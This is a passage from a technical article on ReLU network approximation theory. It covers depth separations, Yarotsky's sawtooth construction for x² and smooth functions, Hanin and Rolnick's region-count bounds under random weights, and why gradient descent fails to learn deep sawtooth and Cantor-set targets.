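neurons to compute such a function exactly.

For example, a deep network with 25 hidden layers of five neurons has 125 neurons, but a network with five hidden layers needs at least 7,812 to compute the same function. Arora and colleagues also prove a version for approximation, under which a network with five hidden layers needs about 6,700 neurons to approximate the function with an average error of 1/64. The gap appears at much smaller network sizes than in Telgarsky's theorem.

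Bresler and Nagaraj (2020), in *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth*, study whole classes of functions instead of individual hard examples. For each number D of ReLU layers, they define a class and find, up to constant factors, the best rate at which networks with D layers can approximate it. Networks with fewer layers have a strictly worse rate. Their proof also relies on the fact that deep networks can produce highly oscillating functions with few neurons.

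### Approximating x²

Sawtooths are also useful for approximating functions that don't oscillate. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, Yarotsky (2016) combined them to approximate x² on [0, 1].

The approximation of x² starts with the line y = x, which agrees with x² at 0 and 1 but is too high in between, by 1/4 at the midpoint. Subtracting a quarter of the tent map corrects the midpoint and leaves the endpoints unchanged, so the result agrees with x² at 0, 1/2 and 1.

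The same step works at every scale. Suppose that f_m is the piecewise affine function that agrees with x² at all multiples of 1/2^m. On a piece from a to a + h, where h = 1/2^m, it exceeds x² by

(x − a)(a + h − x),

which is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. This excess depends on the width of the piece but not on its position, because x² has the same curvature everywhere. All 2^m pieces therefore need the same correction, a tent of height h²/4 = 1/4^(m+1). The (m + 1)-fold sawtooth is 0 at the ends of every piece and 1 at every midpoint. Dividing it by 4^(m+1) gives all the corrections at once.

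Writing S_k for the k-fold sawtooth, the approximation after m steps is

f_m(x) = x − S_1(x)/4 − S_2(x)/4² − … − S_m(x)/4^m.

The function f_m has 2^m equal pieces and approximates x^2 on [0, 1] with a maximum error of 2^(−2m−2). For m = 5, it has 32 pieces and a maximum error of 2^(−12), or about 0.00024. At x = 0.3, the five sawtooths take the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, so f_5(0.3) is about 0.09023, while the exact square is 0.09.

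Two neurons per layer compute the next sawtooth, and a third can carry the running total, so five layers need at most 15 neurons. Each additional layer divides the error by four, so the numbers of layers and neurons grow only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

Without depth, high accuracy requires many neurons. The best affine approximation to x² on an interval of width h has a maximum error of h²/8, so approximating x² on [0, 1] to within ε requires at least 1/√(8ε) pieces. For ε = 10^(−12), that is about 354,000 pieces and nearly as many neurons in a single hidden layer. Yarotsky's construction reaches the same accuracy with 57 neurons in 19 layers.

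A moderate number of layers already removes the need for most of these neurons. For a network with three hidden layers of equal width, the limit on pieces requires only 70 neurons per layer. Depth doesn't help at low accuracy. For ε = 0.01, four pieces are enough, and a single hidden layer of four neurons can produce them, whereas Yarotsky's construction needs three layers. Exponentially many pieces are useful here only when the allowed error is exponentially small.

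Yarotsky extends the lower bound to every twice continuously differentiable function that is not affine. To approximate such a function to within ε, a network with H hidden layers needs at least c·ε^(−1/(2H)) neurons, where c depends on the function and on H. The reason is again that a network with too few neurons has few linear pieces, so at least one piece must be long, and the target curves away from it.

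### From squares to smooth functions

A network that can square can also multiply. For x and y between 0 and 1,

xy = 2·[((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)²],

so three copies of the squaring network give an approximate product. With m = 5 in each copy, the error is at most 2^(−10), or about 0.001. Repeated multiplication gives powers, and weighted sums of powers give polynomials. For any fixed polynomial, the number of neurons still grows only like log(1/ε).

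Yarotsky's construction for general smooth functions covers all functions on the cube [0, 1]^d whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in size. It has three steps.

1. Place a grid with N + 1 points along each axis, and give each grid point a bump function that is zero except near that point. Together the bumps add up to 1 everywhere.
2. At each grid point, take the Taylor polynomial of the target, which matches its value and its derivatives up to order n − 1. Multiply it by the bump and add up the results. The error is at most a constant times N^(−n).
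3. Replace each product with the approximate multiplication network.

An error of ε requires N to be of order ε^(−1/n), which gives about ε^(−d/n) grid points. Each one needs a subnetwork with of order log(1/ε) neurons. The whole network therefore has depth of order log(1/ε) and

c · ε^(−d/n) · (log(1/ε) + 1)

weights, where c depends on d and n.

The factor ε^(−d/n) grows exponentially with the number of inputs d. For functions with two bounded derivatives and an error of 0.01, it is 100 with two inputs, 10^10 with ten, and 10^784 with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image. Extra smoothness can offset extra inputs, but n, the number of bounded derivatives, must grow in proportion to d to keep the factor constant.

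The exponential number of pieces doesn't reduce this factor. Yarotsky notes that networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function already achieve ε^(−d/n). A ReLU network has flat pieces and approximates curvature with sawtooths, which adds a logarithmic factor to its size. Comparing his bounds proves that unlimited depth is more efficient than H hidden layers when n is greater than 2Hd. For two inputs and three hidden layers, this requires a target with more than 12 bounded derivatives. For less smooth targets, the comparison doesn't settle which is more efficient.

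### How much freedom the regions have

The pieces of a deep network cannot all vary independently, because the network has far fewer parameters than pieces. With one input and two neurons per layer, each additional layer can double the number of pieces but adds only six parameters. At 30 layers, 181 weights and biases determine up to 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) pieces.

In a ten-layer sawtooth, for example, the last layer receives a function with 512 pieces, each of which crosses 1/2 once. Suppose we change the bias of the last layer's second neuron so that the neuron switches at 0.4 instead of 1/2. All 512 breakpoints it creates then move by about 0.0002, alternately left and right, and no change to the bias can move just one of them.

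DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) warn in *Neural Network Approximation* that the functions a deep network can compute are far from all the functions with the same number of breakpoints. Nobody has a good description of which ones it can compute. They pose this as an open problem even for functions whose breakpoints all lie at multiples of 1/2^n.

Telgarsky's 2016 paper measures the same limitation with random labels. It considers a fixed ReLU network design with p parameters, l layers and m neurons. If the number of randomly labelled points is at least about 8pl²·ln(8emp(l + 1)), where e ≈ 2.718, then with high probability every choice of weights mislabels at least a quarter of them. For the network with 30 layers of two neurons, this threshold is about 22 million points. The same network can label 1.07 billion points perfectly if the labels alternate, because its many pieces can fit that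 regular pattern.

The approximation of x² works so well because every piece needs the same correction. A general smooth function needs different corrections in different places, and the network has to store them in its weights. Specifying a function in Yarotsky's class to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/n) bits. If each weight holds only a limited number of bits, the network needs correspondingly many weights, regardless of how many regions it has. It can use far fewer weights only if each one stores more bits.

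### Faster rates need weights that jump

In Yarotsky's construction for smooth functions, only the weights of the final output depend on the target. These weights are Taylor coefficients, so they vary continuously with the target. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that if a method's W parameters depend continuously on the target, it cannot achieve an error below order W^(−n/d) on the whole class. This limit applies to any such method, not only to neural networks.

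A short argument shows why. Suppose the cube contains W + 1 separate bumps, each as high as the smoothness condition allows, which is of order W^(−n/d). The combinations of these bumps in which every coefficient is between −1 and 1 and at least one is exactly 1 or −1 form a W-dimensional surface that is topologically equivalent to a sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this surface to lists of W numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. The method therefore assigns the same parameters, and hence the same approximation, to some function f and its opposite −f. Since f and −f differ by twice the height of a bump at some point, the error for at least one of them is no less than that height.

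Networks can approximate functions more accurately when their weights need not vary continuously with the target function. *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2017) first proved a gain of at least a logarithmic factor for functions of one variable with bounded slope. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) then showed that, for functions of d variables with bounded slope, the error falls from order W^(−1/d) to order W^(−2/d), and that no higher power of 1/W is possible. With two inputs and an error of 0.01, this reduces the number of weights from about 10,000 to about 100, ignoring constants. The depth must grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, but a constant width of 2d + 10 is enough.

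In the faster construction, the network interpolates the target on a coarse grid, then corrects the remaining error on a finer one. Yarotsky rounds the corrections so that those at neighbouring grid points differ by −1, 0 or 1 units. He writes these differences as the digits of a base-3 number and stores all the digits for one patch of the coarse grid in a single weight. The deep part of the network extracts the digits one at a time by multiplying by three, splitting off the whole-number part and repeating with the remainder.

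At the fastest rate, the number of patches and the number of digits in each patch's weight are both on the order of W. The network therefore stores about W² digits in W weights, which is why the exponent doubles.

Because of the rounding, the weights depend discontinuously on the target. A tiny change in the target can move a correction across a rounding boundary and change a digit, and changing the first digit by one moves the weight by 1/3. Reading the digits also requires great precision. With two inputs and a fine grid five times as dense as the coarse one, each patch has 81 digits. Storing them takes 129 bits, while a double-precision number has 53 bits of precision. To separate the digits, the network also needs functions with slopes above 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38.

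This faster rate doesn't require exponentially many linear regions. The approximation is affine on each cell of the finer grid, and the number of cells is of order W², which is only polynomially larger than the number of weights.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews later results that treat width and depth separately. If the target changes by at most order r^β over a distance r, with β between 0 and 1, the error falls as (width × depth)^(−2β/d), up to logarithmic factors. With fixed width and β = 1, this is the same W^(−2/d) rate.

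Researchers disagree about how much the discontinuity matters. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) compares such results to a space-filling curve. A curve that winds enough passes close to every function in a class, so a single parameter, the position along the curve, can approximate any of them to any accuracy. But a small error in that parameter can produce a completely different function. DeVore and colleagues likewise conclude that deep networks gain approximation power by giving up numerical stability. They list as an open question how much of the gain would remain if the parameters had to be stable.

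Yarotsky points out that even with one hidden layer, the weights that give the smallest error generally depend discontinuously on the target. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) adds that the 1989 limit applies to the worst function in a class. The paper leaves open whether many functions that arise in practice still allow fast rates with continuously chosen weights.

### Depth separations that do not count regions

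Depth can also make a difference when there are very few regions. Consider a pyramid over the plane,

max(0, 1 − |x| − |y|).

The pyramid function max(0, 1 − |x| − |y|) has four sloping faces and is zero everywhere else, so it has five linear regions. Four neurons in a first hidden layer give |x| and |y|, and one neuron in a second hidden layer computes the function from them. No network with a single hidden layer, however wide, can compute it exactly over the whole plane.

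DeVore and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot exactly compute any function of two or more inputs that is zero outside a bounded set but not zero everywhere. In such a network, each neuron (or group of neurons that switch on the same line) creates a crease along an entire straight line, and the slope changes by the same amount all along it. The line extends beyond the pyramid, where the function is flat, so the change of slope must be zero there and therefore along the whole line. A wide enough single hidden layer can still approximate the pyramid on any bounded region.

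Arora and colleagues prove that, for d inputs, ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough to compute every continuous piecewise affine function exactly, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With two inputs, this is two layers. A network with two hidden layers can therefore compute any function that [32, 32, 32] can, though perhaps only with a very large number of neurons.

Eldan and Shamir's *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) proves that approximating some functions of d inputs takes only polynomially many neurons in d with two hidden layers, but exponentially many with one. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the result.

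The hard functions are radial, so their value depends only on the distance from the origin. In a network with two hidden layers, the first layer can approximate the squares x₁², …, x_d², whose sum is the squared distance, and the second then only has to approximate a function of that sum. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's output varies in only one direction, so its Fourier frequencies all lie along one line. A rapidly varying radial function has frequencies spread evenly over all directions, and covering them in high dimensions takes exponentially many neurons.

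This argument does not depend on a shortage of regions. With 100 inputs, a single hidden layer of 200 neurons can have more than 2^199 linear regions. The theorem also covers smooth activation functions, and networks that use them generally have no linear regions.

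## How many regions random weights give

Training starts from random weights, not the carefully chosen ones that produce a sawtooth. In 2019, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, with random weights, the expected number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of neurons. They expected the number of regions to grow like the nth power of the number of neurons when there are n inputs, and proved an upper bound of this form in a second 2019 paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

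### Crossings on a line

In a network with one input x, a neuron's pre-activation is s(x) + b, where b is the bias and we call s(x) the neuron's signal. The neuron switches on or off where s(x) = −b, so it adds at most one breakpoint each time the graph of s crosses the level −b.

Now fix every weight and bias except b. A stretch of the graph that climbs from 0 to 0.3 crosses every level between 0 and 0.3 once. Adding up the crossings over all levels therefore gives the total variation of s, the total amount by which s goes up and down. If the probability density of b never exceeds C_bias, then

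expected crossings ≤ C_bias × total variation of s.

For example, suppose s runs back and forth between 0.49 and 0.51 in 512 affine pieces. Its total variation is 512 × 0.02 = 10.24. If −b is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its density is 1 and the expected number of crossings is 10.24. There is a 2 per cent chance that −b falls between 0.49 and 0.51, in which case s crosses it 512 times. Otherwise s never crosses it.

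The total variation over an interval is the average steepness |s′| times the length of the interval. If the expected value of |s′(x)| is at most C_grad for every neuron and every x, adding up the crossings of all N neurons gives

expected regions in an interval of length ℓ ≤ 1 + N · C_grad · C_bias · ℓ.

A neuron can therefore add many breakpoints on average only if its signal is steep or its bias reliably falls in a narrow band where the signal oscillates. In the ten-layer sawtooth, for example, the signal entering the last layer has a slope of 512 or −512 everywhere.

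Hanin and Rolnick's theorem is an exact formula for a fully connected network with one output. The expected number of breakpoints in an interval is the sum, over all neurons, of

∫ E[|s′(x)| · ρ(−s(x)) · g(x)] dx.

Here ρ is the density of the neuron's bias given all the other weights and biases. The factor g(x) is 1 if a path of active neurons leads from the neuron to the output at x, and 0 if the neuron cannot affect the output there. The formula assumes that the weights have a joint probability density and that any group of biases has one given all the other parameters.

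Hanin and Rolnick turn the formula into a bound by also assuming that the weights and biases are independent and that the average gradients have a common upper limit. Their constant per neuron and unit of length is 2·C_grad·C_bias, twice the one derived above. For symmetric random weights with the usual variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, they prove a lower bound that is also proportional to N, although its constant can shrink with depth. The upper bound also applies along any line or curve through a larger input space.

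### Regions in a plane and beyond

With two inputs, the same formula gives the expected total length of the boundaries between regions, which again grows like the number of neurons. It follows that a random point lies, on average, at least a constant divided by N away from the nearest boundary. Counting the regions themselves takes a further argument, which Hanin and Rolnick supply for n inputs under these conditions:

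1. The network is feed-forward and has one output, and no two connections share a weight. (This excludes convolutional networks.)
2. The weights have a joint probability density.
3. Any group of biases has a density given all the weights and the other biases.
4. There is a constant C_grad such that, for every neuron, every input and every m ≥ 1, the expected mth power of the length of the signal's gradient is at most C_grad^m.
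5. There is a constant C_bias such that, for any k neurons, the joint density of their biases given all the other parameters is at most C_bias^k.

Then there are constants T and δ₀, which depend only on C_grad and C_bias, such that every cube with sides longer than δ₀ satisfies

expected activation regions in the cube / volume of the cube ≤ (T·N)ⁿ / n!

when the network has at least as many neurons as inputs. With fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is 2^N. The minimum size is necessary because even a tiny cube meets at least one region, so the count per unit volume grows without limit as the cube shrinks.

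Normally distributed weights don't satisfy the condition on gradients as stated, because no single constant works for every m. The proof still holds because it only uses values of m up to n.

With two inputs, the proof bounds the number of regions by counting possible corners. Each activation region is convex, so the part of it inside a square is a convex polygon and has at least one corner. That corner is either a corner of the square, which touches one region; a point where a neuron's zero set meets an edge of the square, which touches at most two; or a point inside the square where two neurons' zero sets cross, which touches at most four. A bound on the expected number of these points therefore gives a bound on the expected number of regions. Each pair of neurons contributes at most (2·C_grad·C_bias)² crossings per unit area on average. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the bound grows like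 N²/2. With n inputs, the proof uses groups of n neurons instead of pairs, so the bound grows like Nⁿ/n!.

For the network [32, 32, 32] with two inputs, weights of the usual variance and normal biases with standard deviation 1, C_grad is √2 and C_bias is about 0.40. In a unit square, the expected number of corner points is at most 4 in the first case, 433 in the second and 5,806 in the third. Multiplying these by 1, 2 and 4 and adding the results gives a bound of about 24,000 on the expected number of regions. The final formula is much looser because the proof replaces this sum with a simpler, larger expression. Tseran and Montúfar (2021) write T explicitly as 32·C_grad·C_bias in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks*, which makes the formula's bound about 1.5 million.

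The bound also depends heavily on the spread of the biases. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments use a standard deviation of 0.001, for which the formula allows about 1.5 trillion regions per unit square, far above the upper limit of 148 million for any choice of weights. But the number of regions in the whole plane doesn't depend on this spread, because multiplying every bias by 0.001 only shrinks the pattern of regions towards the origin, without adding or removing any. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that the bound grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons.

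The exponent in the average-case bound is the number of inputs, so the bound is weak when there are many inputs. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes the maximum number of regions as exponential in both the number of inputs and the number of layers. The average-case bound removes only the exponential dependence on layers. For 96 neurons and the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, the average-case bound is 2^96, the number of conceivable activation patterns.

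### Why depth drops out

With random weights, the average number of regions does not grow exponentially with depth, because random layers do not make signals steeper on average. It would grow exponentially if each layer multiplied the number of regions by a constant above one.

A neuron that receives m outputs from the previous layer has weights with variance 2/m. At any given input, each of those m neurons is on with probability 1/2. If their signals have an average squared gradient of 2, then the next signal has an average squared gradient of

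m · (2/m) · (1/2) · 2 = 2.

The average squared gradient is also 2 in the first layer, so it is 2 in every layer, whereas the sawtooth's slope doubles with each layer.

Hanin and Rolnick use this to estimate the total number of regions. Inside one activation region of the earlier layers, a neuron's zero set is a straight line, and its direction and position are about as random as those of a first-layer neuron. In wide networks, the gradients of different neurons in a layer are only weakly correlated, so Hanin and Rolnick treat the lines as independent. Each neuron then adds about the same number of regions whichever layer it is in, and a deep network has about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons. For a [32, 32, 32] network, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, while the maximum is at least 34,668,544.

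This figure comes from a heuristic argument, not from the theorem, whose constants are far too large to give it. Direct counts support it. Hanin and Rolnick found that randomly initialised [32, 32, 32] networks with two inputs have approximately 4,608 regions. They also found close to one region per neuron at initialisation along lines through the origin and an MNIST image. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows the graphs of two random networks, a shallow one with 114 pieces and a deep one with 110.

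For networks with one input, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, calculated the average number of linear pieces over the whole input line in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off exactly once along the line, and each later neuron does so once on average, so the expected number of pieces is approximately the number of neurons plus one. A [32, 32, 32] network, which has 96 neurons, would therefore have about 97 pieces on average with random weights, compared with 35,937 with the best weights.

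Their calculation starts from the variance of a pre-activation. If the biases have standard deviation σ, this variance is 2x² + ℓσ² in layer ℓ. From the correlation between the pre-activations at two nearby inputs, they obtain the probability that the sign changes between them. A neuron in layer ℓ switches near x with density

√(2ℓ)·σ / (π(2x² + ℓσ²)).

The area under this curve is 1 for every layer, so depth doesn't change the expected number of switches. But half of them are expected to lie within σ·√(ℓ/2) of the origin, so breakpoints are more spread out in deeper layers. With σ = 1, the formula gives about 43 breakpoints per unit length at the origin for one layer of 96 neurons, and about 33 for three layers of 32.

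With three or more inputs, depth can still enter the theorem through C_grad, because the proof then needs the third and higher powers of the gradient. The known upper bounds on these powers grow exponentially with 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L, the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. This sum is 0.09 for [32, 32, 32], but with two neurons per layer it is L/2, so the bounds grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick argue that networks with a large sum are numerically unstable at initialisation, so the constant is moderate for any fully connected network stable enough to begin training.

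### Adding noise to the sawtooth

Even if random weights rarely give exponentially many regions, weights near the specially chosen ones could still do so often. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on Telgarsky's network, which produces 2ⁿ teeth with 3n + 4 neurons. They added normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases, and most of the linear pieces disappeared.

With noise, some pieces stop short of 1/2, so the next layer doesn't split them. Others fall below zero, where the ReLU flattens them. The errors also carry into every later layer, so they can remove pieces at more points in a deep network.

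The test is a single example, published as two graphs without a count of the pieces. It does not rule out exponential growth when the errors are smaller or more regular. For example, if the output weights of every tent map are 10 per cent too small, each tent has a height of 0.9 instead of 1, but ten such layers still produce 628 pieces. The exact sawtooth has 1,024, and a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21. This uniform error damages the sawtooth much less than independent errors in all its parameters do.

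### Does the output curve grow longer with depth?

An earlier result appeared to contradict the idea that random deep networks are simple. Raghu and colleagues moved the input along a curve and measured the length of the curve that each layer's output traces, which they call trajectory length. They concluded that this length grows exponentially with depth in random networks. For a single output, trajectory length equals total variation, the quantity that limits crossings.

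How fast the length grows depends on the size of the weights. For wide layers of width k whose weights have variance σ_w²/k, Raghu and colleagues' lower bound on the length grows by a factor of about σ_w per layer. The standard initialisation has σ_w = √2, so the length would grow by at least about 41 per cent per layer.

Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that the published formula omits a 2 from the denominator, which its authors confirmed. The correct factor is about σ_w/2, or 0.71 under the standard initialisation. A lower bound that shrinks with depth leaves open whether the length itself grows, so Hanin and colleagues calculated the expected length directly. It equals a constant that depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, multiplied by approximately

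exp(−(5/8)·(1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L)).

This factor is 0.99 for one layer of 96 neurons, 0.94 for three layers of 32 and 0.82 for ten layers of 32. The expected length therefore falls slightly with depth. Its variance is at most the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, at any depth.

The length could grow exponentially if each layer always stretched most the direction that the previous layer had stretched most, but independent random layers don't line up this way. Hanin and colleagues checked the formula on networks with five inputs and five outputs, using 500 random initialisations for each architecture, and the averages closely matched it. In preliminary tests, the length also declined modestly with depth in convolutional networks and networks with skip connections.

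Larger weights make the curve's length grow exponentially with depth. In a network with L layers of weights, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the expected length by c^L. With c = √2 and ten layers, the curve becomes 32 times as long on average. But a longer curve doesn't necessarily cross more regions, because multiplying every weight in a ReLU network without biases by a positive number doesn't change any activation patterns.

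In a network with biases, multiplying the weights by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases in layer j by c^j. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that this rescaling roughly preserves the total number of regions, and they found that the number did not depend strongly on the scale of the weights at initialisation. Raghu and colleagues observed exponentially many switches, but mainly in networks whose activation functions level off at both ends, such as hard tanh, which clips its input to between −1 and 1. For such functions, larger weights push neurons from one flat end to the other more often. A ReLU switches only at zero, and rescaling a pre-activation doesn't change where it crosses zero.

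### What an average leaves out

A low average still allows for rare networks with very many regions. If the average for [32, 32, 32] is 4,608, then at most one random network in about 7,500 can have 34,668,544 regions or more, since a larger share would raise the average above 4,608. The true probability may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't give a tighter bound.

The number of regions also varies from one random network to the next if the networks have more than one hidden layer. With only one, almost all choices of weights give the same number. Hanin and Rolnick believe that depth affects this variation more than it affects the average, but they do not prove it.

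Tseran and Montúfar found that maxout networks have a low average number of regions but a very wide range of possible counts. A maxout unit of rank K outputs the largest of K affine functions of its inputs. A ReLU is the special case in which K is 2 and one of the functions is always zero. They prove that a [32, 32, 32] network of rank-2 maxout units with two inputs has exactly 17^j regions in the unit square on a set of parameters with positive volume, for each j from 0 to 6. The possible counts therefore include 1, 289 and 24,137,569, and parameters drawn from a density that is positive everywhere have some chance of producing each of them.

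The average is nevertheless polynomial in the number of units. Under conditions like those for ReLU networks, the expected number of regions per unit volume is at most

(T·K·N)ⁿ · C(nK, 2n) / n!,

which grows like Nⁿ for a fixed rank and number of inputs. In experiments with two inputs, rank-2 units and 30 random initialisations per architecture, the counts followed N²/2 up to a constant. They depended more on the total number of units than on depth. For some weight distributions and higher ranks, deeper networks even had fewer regions.

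Tseran and Montúfar also bound the expected number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, the set of inputs where a classifier changes its answer. For two classes, this number grows at most like N^(n−1), so with two input dimensions it is at most proportional to the number of units.

With probability one, a maxout network has at least C(n₁, 0) + … + C(n₁, n) regions, where n₁ is the width of the first layer and n is the number of inputs. For a first layer of 32 units and two inputs, that is 529. A ReLU network with several layers has no comparable minimum, because one of its later layers may output zero for every input.

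### Networks without biases

Many networks start with all biases at zero. The theorem excludes this case, because no finite C_bias can limit the density of a bias that is always zero. The bound tends to infinity as C_bias grows, but Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting all biases to zero never increases the total number of activation regions.

Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number, so no neuron switches on or off. Each region is therefore a cone that extends from the origin to infinity. Adding biases hardly matters far from the origin, because the signals there are much larger. Every activation pattern of the original network therefore still occurs somewhere, so the network with biases has at least as many regions.

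Removing the biases can greatly reduce the number of regions. A single layer of 96 neurons without biases cuts the plane along 96 lines through the origin, which makes 192 regions instead of the 4,657 possible with biases. For n inputs, Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that the count should grow like the (n − 1)th power of the number of neurons, since every region is a cone that must pass through the surface of a cube around the origin. With the small biases in their experiments, the regions still look almost like cones outside a small area around the origin.

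### Why the theorem does not settle training

The theorem does not require the weights to be independent or freshly initialised. Training turns random initial weights into random final weights, and the theorem applies to those too if they meet its conditions. The average is then over many training runs. Hanin and Rolnick consider it reasonable to expect the required probability densities to exist during training. But they cannot guarantee that C_grad and C_bias stay moderate, and they write that there is "no a priori reason" why they must.

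Gradient descent can increase C_grad by making the weights larger or by aligning the layers so that each one stretches the directions the previous layer stretched. Either change makes signals steeper and allows more crossings.

C_bias is an upper bound on the density of each bias given all the other parameters, so it can grow even if the biases remain widely spread across training runs. If training coordinates a bias with the weights around it, those weights almost determine its value, and its conditional density becomes very high. The random bias in the crossing argument may then no longer miss a narrow band of oscillations.

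The conditions alone exclude little. Suppose a training method always ended near the ten-layer sawtooth, with each parameter spread evenly and independently within 0.001 of its ideal value. All the required densities would exist. Each bias would have a density of 500, and the signals entering the last layer would have slopes of about 512. The crossing bound would allow each neuron in that layer about 512 × 500 = 256,000 crossings on [0, 1]. The exact sawtooth needs only 512, so the bound would not rule it out.

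Hanin and Rolnick believe C_grad stays bounded in very wide networks, where each weight barely moves during training, but they have not verified all the details. They have no such argument for networks of ordinary width, and they counted regions during training instead.

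## What theory says gradient descent can learn

Gradient descent can find the sawtooth only if some small change to the weights makes the network's output noticeably closer to it. A short calculation shows that if the network doesn't yet oscillate, no small change to a single weight does this.

### Why the sawtooth barely affects the gradient

The network f has one input x, uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. The target is the L-fold sawtooth S, which has 2^L pieces and an average value of 1/2. The function S − 1/2 repeats with period 2^(−(L−1)) and integrates to zero over each period.

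Let H(x) be the integral of S − 1/2 from 0 to x. In the first quarter of a period, S − 1/2 climbs from −1/2 to 0, so H falls by the area of a triangle:

½ · ½ · ¼ · 2^(−(L−1)) = 2^(−(L+3)).

H returns to zero by the middle of the period, then rises to 2^(−(L+3)) and returns to zero again. Its size never exceeds 2^(−(L+3)).

Now let g be any function with total variation V on [0, 1]. Since H is zero at both ends of the interval, integration by parts gives

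∫ (S − 1/2)·g dx = −∫ H dg,

and the right-hand side is at most V · 2^(−(L+3)) in size. A function that varies slowly is almost constant over one tooth, so the parts of the tooth above and below 1/2 cancel.

To apply this to training, let g be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight, seen as a function of x. The derivative of the expected squared loss is

2∫ (f − S)·g dx = 2∫ (f − 1/2)·g dx − 2∫ (S − 1/2)·g dx.

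The first term on the right is the gradient for a constant target of 1/2. Only the second term depends on the sawtooth, and it is at most V · 2^(−(L+2)).

For L = 10, this limit is V/4,096. In a network with one hidden layer and no weight above 1 in absolute value, V is at most 2, so each component of the gradient is within 0.0005 of what it would be if the target were the constant 1/2. Gradient descent therefore moves the network towards that constant, whose mean squared error is 1/12.

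In practice, training estimates the gradient from examples. With 100 examples and a derivative g of size about 1, the random error in the second term is about 0.06, more than 100 times the largest possible signal. Reducing the error to the size of that signal would take more than a million examples.

The bound weakens as the network begins to oscillate, because V grows. Suppose the first nine layers already compute the nine-fold sawtooth S₉. The derivative with respect to the output weight of the last layer's second neuron is then ReLU(S₉ − 1/2), which rises to 1/2 and falls back 256 times. Its total variation is 256, so the bound is 0.0625, and the target's contribution to the gradient is 1/24, or about 0.042. If only the first five layers were right, the corresponding function would have 16 peaks and the bound would be 0.004. The last fold is therefore easy to learn once the others are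 in place, but the loss provides almost no gradient toward forming the early ones.

The same calculation applies to the sawtooths in Yarotsky's approximation of x². The k-fold sawtooth has a coefficient of 1/4^k in that approximation, so it contributes at most V · 2^(−(3k+2)) to the gradient. That bound is V/32 for k = 1 and V/131,072 for k = 5. Training can still fit x² to moderate accuracy, for example with a few dozen separately placed breakpoints, but the gradient provides very little signal for building the finer sawtooths.

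### Data with a fractal pattern

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, found a similar obstacle in classification. Their data come from fractals built by starting with an interval or a square, replacing the shape with r smaller copies of itself, and repeating this n times. Points inside the final set are positive examples, and the rest are negative.

A deep network can classify these points perfectly with a number of neurons proportional to n, by folding the r copies onto one another at each level. A perfect classifier needs at least rⁿ linear regions, because the line between two of the smallest copies passes through an area labeled negative. A network with too few layers must be exponentially wide to reach that number.

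How hard the data are to learn depends on where the negative examples lie. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz define an approximation curve P(j), the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the first j levels of the fractal. The curve rises from P(0) = 1/2 to P(n) = 1. A fairly shallow network can do well if the curve rises early. If it stays at 1/2 until the last level, the coarse structure doesn't help tell the classes apart.

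For the Cantor set, built by repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval, they prove that the second kind of data stops gradient descent at the first step. After j levels the remaining intervals have a total length of (2/3)^j, so as j grows, random neurons become unlikely to switch inside any of them. On an interval where no neuron switches, the derivative of the output with respect to any weight is an affine function of x. The positive examples lie in the outer thirds of the interval and the negative ones in the middle third, so the two groups have the same average position. Their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly, and the network stays at an error of 1/2.

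For a network with t layers of weights and width k, the proof requires a Cantor set with more than ln(4tk²/δ)/ln(3/2) levels for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ. For a [32, 32, 32] network with one input and δ = 0.01, this means 37 levels. The smallest intervals then have length 3^(−37), about 2 × 10^(−18), which is finer than the spacing of double-precision numbers near 1, so the guarantee applies only when a computer can no longer store the data properly. The guarantee is also for the exact gradient. For stochastic gradient descent, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss is so flat around typical weights that random steps are very unlikely to find a good solution.

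Their experiments show the effect with only five levels. They trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set, which has four copies per level and so 1,024 small rectangles after five. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels, the best networks of depth five had almost no error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. Accuracy dropped sharply as the negative examples moved to the finest level. This did not happen with the Sierpinski triangle, where the position of the negative examples made no difference once the network was wide enough. The triangle has only 243 copies after five levels, so it may be an easy problem anyway.

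The successful runs are evidence that training can use depth on a target with many separate parts. But 1,024 regions is not many for a network with two inputs. By Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, such a network with 46 neurons and random weights has about 1,058.

### Targets that shallow networks cannot begin to approximate

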